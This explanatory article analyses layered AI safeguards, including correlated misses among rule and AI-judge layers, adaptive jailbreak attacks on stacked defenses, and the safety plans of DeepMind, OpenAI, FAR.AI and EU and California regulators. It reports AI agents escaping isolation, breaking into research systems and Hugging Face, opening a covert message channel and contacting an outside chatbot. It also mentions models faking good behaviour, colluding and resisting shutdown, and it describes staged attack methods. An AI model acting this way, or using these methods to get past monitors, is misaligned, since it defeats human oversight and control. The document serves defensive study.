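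Combining programs still helped considerably. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million tests, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. According to Ghanem, voting among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

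Any one of the safeguards around a model can usually block a request, so harm gets through only if every layer misses it. A stack can therefore tolerate more misses than a majority vote among three programs, which fails when two of them are wrong. But a single layer's false alarm is enough to refuse a harmless request.

### One set of rules and four AI judges

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database with one command. Companies therefore check each action before it runs, often with a set of fixed rules and one or more AI judges. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often these checks miss the same actions.

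Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block. The rule layer contains 174 text patterns and blocks or flags actions that match them. The four judges are chat models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) that read each action and allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. An action counts as missed if the layer allows it or only warns about it.

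| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

The two judges both missed almost five times as many actions as they would have if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the worked example. The rules alone missed more actions than either judge alone, but a judge paired with the rules caught more than the two judges together, because the judge recognized most of the actions that matched no pattern.

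This is probably because the rules and the judges work in different ways. A pattern catches a forbidden command however reasonable the surrounding text sounds, and a judge can catch a danger that nobody has written a pattern for. Anthropic's probe and classifier also work differently from each other, and they did better together than either did alone.

Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' joint misses beyond what independence predicts, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. Yang could not determine from the experiment what caused the rest.

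### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The last column of the table is a measure that Yang calls multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would let through the same share of harmful actions. For two layers,

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(p₁p₂))

The two judges have a typical miss rate of 0.105 and a joint miss rate of 0.052. Running both gives a company the protection of about one and a third independent layers, since ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is 2.96/2.25, or 1.32.

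For the rules and Claude Opus, the typical miss rate is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125. The negative natural logs of these rates are 2.13 and 4.38, and dividing the second by the first gives 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. The estimate is imprecise because there were only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

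The score can be misleadingly high when one layer is much weaker than the other. If one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses, the second layer adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest score each pair could have had, which is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and Claude Opus.

Pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and pairs combining the rules with one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Larger stacks did far worse than multiplying their layers' individual miss rates would predict. All five layers together missed 2 of the 560 actions, or one in 280, while multiplication predicts roughly one in 280,000. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

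### Picking a layer that adds something

To test whether judges from different companies overlap less, Yang added one from DeepSeek. Pairs that included it were equivalent to 1.31 to 1.43 layers, hardly more than two Claude models, and Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors. Ghanem's explanation is that companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. If Anthropic's Claude-based classifiers share the main model's blind spots, switching to another company's chat model might not help much.

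A layer's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor predictor of what it will add to a stack. Yang formed every possible stack of three from four judges and counted how many of each stack's misses an extra layer would catch. This time, a referral to a person counted as a miss. Across the four stacks, adding the rules caught 86 misses, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing the stacks had missed, because the judges already recognized those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns caught nine harmful actions that the judges had missed, even though it missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone.

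GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person, so its miss rate depends on how referrals are counted. The rate is 1.4% if somebody reviews those actions and stops them, and 9.8% if nobody does. A company that installs this judge without employing reviewers gets only ordinary protection, even though the 1.4% rate looks excellent.

Human reviewers may not be independent either. Ghanem argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions, so the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's verdict can reduce this, but it slows the review somewhat.

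### Unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks

The good result for rules depends on the rules covering the problem. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions on the two of Yang's three collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. It missed 52.9% on the third, which concerned subjects such as cloud identity and software supply chains. Even if those misses are unrelated to a judge's, a layer with that miss rate would still let through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

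Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The experiment detected no correlation between them, but a formal test did not rule out a moderate one. Every layer missed most of the risky commands in a set from another research team, and on that set the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

The more serious limitation is that nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. Yang measured how often the layers fail on the same actions in a fixed collection, but someone who has studied the rules could word a harmful command to avoid every pattern. Yang warns that a company can't treat a score near 2 as protection against such an attacker.

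### Three meanings of "fail together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapt to the safeguards. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 7B, two small open models from 2023. The layers were two filters that examine the surface of the text, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes that read activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares how the model answers slightly altered copies of the request. They then used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests, with three separate runs for each layer.

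When safeguards face an adaptive attacker, "they fail together" can mean three things, and the researchers measured all of them.

| Meaning | How they measured it | Result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful topics get past both layers | Attacked each layer separately and compared which topics succeeded | No pair stood out from the result with no safeguards |
| The same text gets past both layers | Gave every layer the same attack texts | Four layers hardly changed the model's answers |
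| The assembled stack fails | Attacked all the layers at once | The stack did worse than its parts suggested |

Two layers that fail on the same topic may not fail on the same text, because an attacker may need different wording to get past each one. For example, both layers could miss some requests about explosives, yet each might catch the text that defeats the other. The formula for joint misses applies only when both layers receive the same text.

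To learn how much agreement across topics to expect without any safeguards, the researchers ran the attack repeatedly against the bare model. Successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, simply because some topics were easier than others. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, and the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so this comparison couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from having no safeguards. Adjusting for how easy each topic was removed 71% of the correlation, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's argument.

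The two layers are not independent, since their correlation of 0.62 is far from zero. But a researcher who found such a correlation without checking the baseline might wrongly blame it on a weakness that the layers share.

In the test with identical texts, one surface filter and one probe also had a misleading correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any of the 800 attack texts, so the correlation reflected two ineffective safeguards rather than a shared blind spot.

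### One strong layer among seven

The attack succeeded on 74% of topics when Vicuna had no safeguards, 3% when it had only the guard model, and 65% to 75% when it had only one of the other six layers.

Multiplying those six figures gives a predicted 14% let through for the six weaker layers together, which is far too low because it counts the attack's own failures six times. The attack succeeds only 74% of the time even when nothing is blocked, so the same method would predict that six layers that blocked nothing would let through 16% (0.74 to the sixth power). A more careful estimate counts only the topics on which the attack had beaten all six layers separately, which gives 47%. When the researchers attacked the six layers stacked together, 57% got through. The best single layer had let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced the share by about 7 percentage points.

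All seven layers together let through 2%. Removing the guard model raises this to 57%, even though six safeguards remain, so the stack comes close to failing the removal test.

The guard model was also less dependable than the first attack suggested, and a developer who had tested only that attack would have badly overestimated it. A second attack, in which another AI model rewrote the requests, got past the guard on 19% of topics, compared with 3% for the first attack, even though it made only a thirtieth as many attempts. The second attack did much worse than the first against each of the other layers, possibly because it made fewer attempts.

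The results on Llama-2 are harder to interpret because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of topics without safeguards, and the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs. But the assembled stack again did worse than predicted from its parts. Without the guard model, it let through 6.3% of topics, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best on weak safeguards, since a layer that almost never fails provides too few failures to compare. Their experiment shows how misleading the usual calculations can be, but it provides much less evidence about how often the strong classifiers around today's leading models fail together. Measuring that would take a very large number of attacks.

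### False refusals add up

Each new layer can also refuse harmless requests. If two layers each refuse 10% of harmless requests independently, together they refuse 19%. The total falls to 15.4% if their refusals have a correlation of 0.4, and to 10% if they refuse exactly the same ones. Layers that make the same mistakes therefore refuse fewer harmless requests in total, but they also let more attacks through. A very different second layer may catch more attacks, but it may also frustrate innocent users whose requests the first layer allowed.

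False refusals can add up across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers of a stack around Vicuna on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The bare model refused 8%, and adding a single layer brought the figure to between 8% and 39%. Across separate tests of each layer, 60% of the requests drew at least one refusal. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81%, so the layers' false alarms overlapped considerably.

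The assembled stack refused 83% of the requests, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Two of the layers change the text that the model receives or the way the system chooses an answer, and together they produced refusals that neither had produced alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused all but two.

No company could sell a chatbot that refused too many harmless requests, so a developer has to loosen each layer as the stack grows. Anthropic allowed its first classifiers half a percentage point of extra refusals. If five independent layers shared that allowance equally, each could refuse only about 0.1% of harmless requests. Raising the thresholds for refusal to meet that limit would let more attacks past every layer, which would remove some of the benefit of having five.

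### Attacks in stages

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI and partner organizations found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) that an attack designed to defeat a layered pipeline in stages could succeed where ordinary attacks had failed.

Developers should make refusals look the same and take the same time whichever layer produced them, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked a request. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. The drawback is that honest users learn less about why the system refused their requests.

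Developers should also keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from any that the public can use. Otherwise an attacker can study a model similar to the filter for as long as they like without triggering alerts on the real service.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend testing the whole pipeline with attacks built to get past several layers. Their own pipeline blocked every ordinary attack they tried with a set of requests about catastrophic weapons, so testing only those attacks would have made its protection look excellent.

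## How do the proposals for defense in depth differ?

Plans for defense in depth address two dangers: misuse, when a person wants a model's help with something harmful, and misalignment, when the model itself pursues something its developer didn't intend. A layer can work well against one and do nothing about the other. Account bans don't restrain a model that misbehaves during training, and keeping a model off the internet during training doesn't affect what it later tells a customer. Anyone counting a plan's layers should therefore count them separately for each danger.

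### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, covers both dangers. It concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as highly skilled people.

To counter misuse, the paper proposes testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the developer would train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, monitor that use and protect the weights. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the paper's explicit appeal to defense in depth concerns misuse.

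The paper proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is better training, including ways for AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. The second, in case this training has failed, is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as if it were an employee nobody fully trusts.

The second line of defense is valuable because it can work when the first has failed. The two lines may still share a weakness, though, since the monitor will often be another language model from the same company.

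The paper proposes that developers combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But it is a research agenda and doesn't show which layers Google's products have or how well those layers work. Fifteen months later, FAR.AI could still break Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cheaply.

### OpenAI's layers from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes measures the company says it already uses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), these measures form four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring backed by people who can intervene.

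OpenAI relies on different layers as a model gets closer to public release. During training, OpenAI doesn't trust alignment alone, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates misuse that spans several accounts. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage.

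The plan responds to a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. 日本時事新聞 reports that they exploited an internal service that supplied software packages. The service gave them a route to the internet and a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The barrier between the agents and the barrier to the internet would have looked separate on a diagram, but both failed through this one service.

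OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack these barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. These results are good evidence that the testing was demanding and that no single barrier was enough.

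### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any of these research jobs. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room records the decision. At the job's next request to a model, the software running the model checks for permission and rejects the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs.

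If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers. Control Room is therefore a single point of failure for OpenAI's research, but losing it doesn't leave the models running unchecked. This is the same principle as the nuclear rule that a protection system should fail into a safe state. It would be more dangerous if a fault made Control Room keep approving a job it should have stopped, because nothing would appear to have failed.

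The 35 seconds also start only after someone decides to act. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Even an instant halt once someone had decided to act would have saved almost none of that time.

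A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for such delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company would halt a flagged process unless staff confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either the rule didn't yet cover the job flagged in September, or it didn't work, or staff wrongly cleared the alert at first. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

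OpenAI also wants safety cases, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star". In the meantime, the company says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. An internal advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The reviewers are somewhat separate from the engineers, but the advisory group and the committee both belong to the organization whose work they judge.

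The new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company under pressure to train its next model faster will be tempted to cut this overhead, and OpenAI can weaken any of these layers itself.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Minimal Standard that FAR.AI proposes for all leading developers. The standard covers only two kinds of misuse: cyberattacks and weapons that could kill many people. It specifies widely available attacks that a system must withstand, including easily found combinations of them, and lets the developer decide how to defend against them.

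The researchers recommend several layers: filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's activations or its written reasoning, and training the model to rank instructions by source. Harmful content may be easier to spot in the reasoning than in the final answer. An attacker may persuade a model to disguise its answer, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow users' style instructions in its reasoning.

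Because FAR.AI attacks the assembled system, its results include any joint failures that those attacks cause. The results don't show which layer blocked the attacks, so a developer with one excellent classifier and no other safeguards could pass. Version 1.0 also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against layered safeguards.

Timm and colleagues say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security, but failing it shows that the developer lacks defenses its competitors already use. Their automatic grader may also make the models look safer than they are. In a sample of 600 attempts that people also labeled, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. It didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

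This standard is voluntary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must assess their models for severe risks, apply suitable safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply, covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it includes both misuse and misalignment.

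The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages. It calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and for security against insiders and non-state outside attackers. It doesn't set a minimum number of layers or require companies to measure how often layers fail together.

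The Code's main advantage over a developer's own plan is that someone outside the company receives the evidence. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to considering whether the reports on its most capable models need updating at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. This matters for layered safeguards because connecting a model to a new tool can open a route that no existing layer covers.

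California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025), the first US state law of its kind, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework. A developer can still drop a safeguard promised in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and explain why.

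Both sets of rules let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain, so a weak framework can become a weak legal obligation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries because new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to models it has released. It also covers some internal use where a model might get around human oversight, but much can go wrong before release, as the July incident showed.

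### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask whether the training methods meant to prevent misalignment would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings, guided by written rules.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on answers from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor.
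- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes the activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger one on the combined result, and repeats the process.

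Safeguards can fail under several conditions. Developers may reject a technique because it costs too much or makes their models less capable. AI may become extremely capable or improve in a sudden jump. A model may learn early in training to fake good behavior, or several systems may collude against the people checking them. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in other areas. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one. Good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations.

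In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to that failure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
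| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques in the top rows are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Combining them would add little protection if one of those conditions arose. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because poor carry-over is the only condition marked "yes" for both. However, a developer using them together would have to pay for the two techniques.

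Dung and Mai argue that funders should often prefer a technique whose failures overlap less with those of existing techniques, even if another technique fails less often. Suppose an existing technique fails in 10% of cases. Adding a technique that fails in only 5% of cases, all of them among that 10%, would leave 5% of cases in which both fail. Adding one that fails independently in 30% of cases would leave 3%.

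Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects develop expensive ideas such as Scientist AI, which a company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for. Companies could investigate whether debate works with current training methods. Dung and Mai also see value in keeping a different technique in reserve, for example in case models start to resist being shut down.

### What the table can't show

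The table is theoretical, and the paper describes it as exploratory. A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques could both have a "yes" for the same condition even if one would fail 1% of the time and the other 60%, and they might fail on different cases. The formulas that predict joint failure require a correlation, which can't be calculated from these entries.

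Some of the paper's explanations also contradict its table. The text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its count from two weaknesses to four. It treats very high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks this "unclear". It also gives representation engineering a moderate cost and omits the technique's problem with carry-over. With so few entries, these differences affect any ranking of the techniques.

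The comparison may also favor ideas that nobody has tested much. Years of use have exposed the weaknesses of RLHF, whereas Scientist AI was still largely a design when Dung and Mai assessed it. Building one might reveal failures that aren't among the seven.

Dung and Mai deliberately left monitoring, safety testing and organizational controls out of their analysis. It gives developers a good reason not to count RLHF and RLAIF as two strong layers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's isolation or an account ban would fail along with them. The principle behind their funding advice is sound, and Yang's measurements are consistent with it, since fixed rules improved a stack of AI judges more than another judge did. But the table is too rough to use for deciding which project to fund.

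### Limits that don't depend on a model's judgment

A company can also limit what an AI system does without relying on another AI to judge whether each action is safe. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend surrounding AI with simpler components, some of them ordinary software that engineers can analyze thoroughly. They argue that nobody understands the inside of a neural network well enough to show, for example, that it will fail no more than once in a million uses, and that testing alone can't make up for that.

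Suppose the online shop lets its chatbot issue refunds. The payment system could cap each refund at the price of the order, send it only to the original card and allow one refund per order. A customer can't change those limits by writing to the chatbot, because the payment system doesn't take the conversation as input. Even a fully jailbroken model could not send the shop's money to a stranger's account.

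This guarantee is much stronger than a low miss rate, but it holds only if the payment software works correctly, the chatbot has no other way to move money, and the shop has chosen the right limits. The system also can't detect when a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, so a thousand dishonest refunds could each satisfy every rule.

In their survey of AI agents, Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs and limiting what its passwords and other credentials can access. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A fixed rule could stop an assistant from sending data outside the company after it has read an email from a stranger. The rule would work whether or not the assistant detected the attack, but it would also block many legitimate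 replies.

Rules based on permissions differ from the pattern-matching rules Yang tested, which did badly on unfamiliar subjects. A permission system blocks any action that nobody has allowed. This stops unfamiliar harmful actions, but it also stops legitimate unfamiliar tasks. Permissions can also allow uses that their designers didn't foresee. OpenAI's package service was an approved part of the research system, and the agents used it as a message board.

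Some limits depend on facts that only AI can supply. A simple calculation can keep a self-driving car at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the system first has to detect that car, usually with a neural network. If the network misses it, the self-driving car may crash even though the calculation is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this risk by perceiving the surroundings in several different ways and by restricting the system to narrow conditions in which engineers can trust it more.

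Fixed rules are least useful when the text itself is harmful. A chatbot can write ransomware without any special permission, because it only has to produce text, so a person or system still has to judge what the text means.

### An attacker who looks for gaps

All these plans face the objection that a clever opponent can make unrelated safeguards fail together. An attacker can learn about each layer and design one request to get past them all, which is why Yang warned against relying on results from a fixed set of test cases. A misaligned model that knows how its monitors work poses the same problem.

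This is a good objection to multiplying miss rates, but extra layers can still help. Suppose an attacker needs 10 hours to beat one layer, 20 for a second and 30 for a third. If the methods for beating each layer are easy to combine, beating all three takes 60 hours, compared with 30 for the strongest alone. If wording that gets past one layer triggers another, it takes longer, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. If the attacker can practice on a private copy, most of that benefit disappears.

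Developers can let their testers attack the whole system and learn from its replies, as McKenzie and colleagues recommended. OpenAI comes close to this when it uses its own models to attack its isolation measures. Layers also need to restrict different things, so that even if a jailbreak gets past every AI judge, the agent still can't spend money it has no permission to spend.

### Complacency

More layers can also change how people behave. In a 2004 article on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can make a site less secure. An added guard may be the insider who helps the thieves, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor and one traitor is enough, hiring ten guards raises the chance of having at least one traitor to 9.6%.

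All three have plausible equivalents in AI. A monitor that can read every conversation is another system for an intruder to take over. The team that runs the classifiers and the log reviewers may each rely on the other to catch what they miss. A company may release a more dangerous model because it trusts its safeguards.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that developers have begun to cite a model's safeguards as the reason it is safe to release. It argues that companies concentrate on blocking misuse through their hosted services and are much less prepared for stolen weights and misalignment, which it considers larger problems. If that is right, good classifiers could lead a company to overestimate how safe it is.

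Sagan's argument is about bad incentives, which developers can change. They can assign each layer to one team and judge that team on how the layer performs with the others switched off. This won't stop executives from taking bigger risks, so the decision to release a more capable model should depend on test results for the whole stack rather than the number of layers. Complacency isn't a reason to use only one safeguard either, since people can also trust a single strong one too much.

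### Reassurance without evidence

A company can describe four layers of defense without having measured any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts graded the leading companies, found a persistent gap between what the companies published in their frameworks and what they did. Companies still lacked basic elements such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for adding safeguards. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's relatively detailed framework but urged it to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

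Outsiders also lack a common way to check the claims. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the research organization GovAI, there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work or comparing them across models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a list of common mitigations and their known limitations, but the list leaves out organizational security, governance and safety culture, where several of the worst failures began.

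Defenders of the layered approach can reply that a published plan at least gives critics something to test. FAR.AI could compare four developers' safeguards because it set a pass mark that didn't depend on how each developer described its own. The September incident at OpenAI shows why details help. A reader who knows only that the company has monitoring and a 35-second halt would not expect that a job could run for more than two hours after an alert.

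Numbers can be misleading if a company chooses which ones to publish. A useful safety case would report how often the whole system fails and how much each layer contributes, and the company would let outsiders repeat at least some of the tests.

### One strong safeguard or several weak ones?

Every layer takes money, computing power and staff time, and may refuse harmless requests, so a developer could do better by putting those resources into one good safeguard. Five layers that each miss half of all attacks would together miss about 3% (0.5⁵) if they were independent, which is the best possible case for them. One safeguard that misses 2% would still do better. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one guard model did more than six weaker safeguards combined.

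But adding even a weak layer to the strong one can be worthwhile. If the weak layer works independently and stops half of what the strong safeguard misses, it cuts the total missed from 2% to 1%. It also gives some protection if the strong safeguard has a serious flaw. The guard model in that experiment missed far more when the researchers changed the attack, so a developer can't be sure that a strong safeguard will stay strong as attacks change.

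Timm and colleagues credit the strong results of the best-defended products, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to more than a year of work on layered defenses. But they didn't test the layers separately, so one or two improved classifiers might account for most of the difference. A sensible developer would first build the strongest safeguard it can against each serious danger, then add a cheap one that works differently, and spend more on further layers only if tests show that they catch what the existing ones miss.

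### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Threat | Layers | What the layers may share | Who can remove one | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's approach | Misuse and misalignment | Better training, then monitoring and restricted access | AI monitors with similar training | The developer | Tests of dangerous abilities, leading to a safety case |
| OpenAI's plan | Misuse and misalignment, from training onwards | Alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring | OpenAI's infrastructure, models and management | OpenAI, though research jobs stop if Control Room fails | Safety reviews now, full safety cases as a goal |
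| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons | The developer's choice, with filters and monitors recommended | Not measured separately | The developer | Resistance to a set of known attacks |
| EU Code of Practice | Misuse, manipulation and loss of control | The developer's choice, suited to the risk | No measurement required | The developer, which must keep its reports to the AI Office up to date | Risk assessments, safeguard tests and model reports |
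| California's Act | Catastrophic risks | Those in the developer's own framework | No measurement required | The developer, which must publish material changes and its reasons | A published framework and incident reports |
| Fixed rules and permissions | Harmful actions by an AI system, whatever the cause | Ordinary software around the AI | The underlying computer, administrators and any AI that supplies the facts | Whoever administers the permissions | Analysis showing that the rules hold and that no other route exists |
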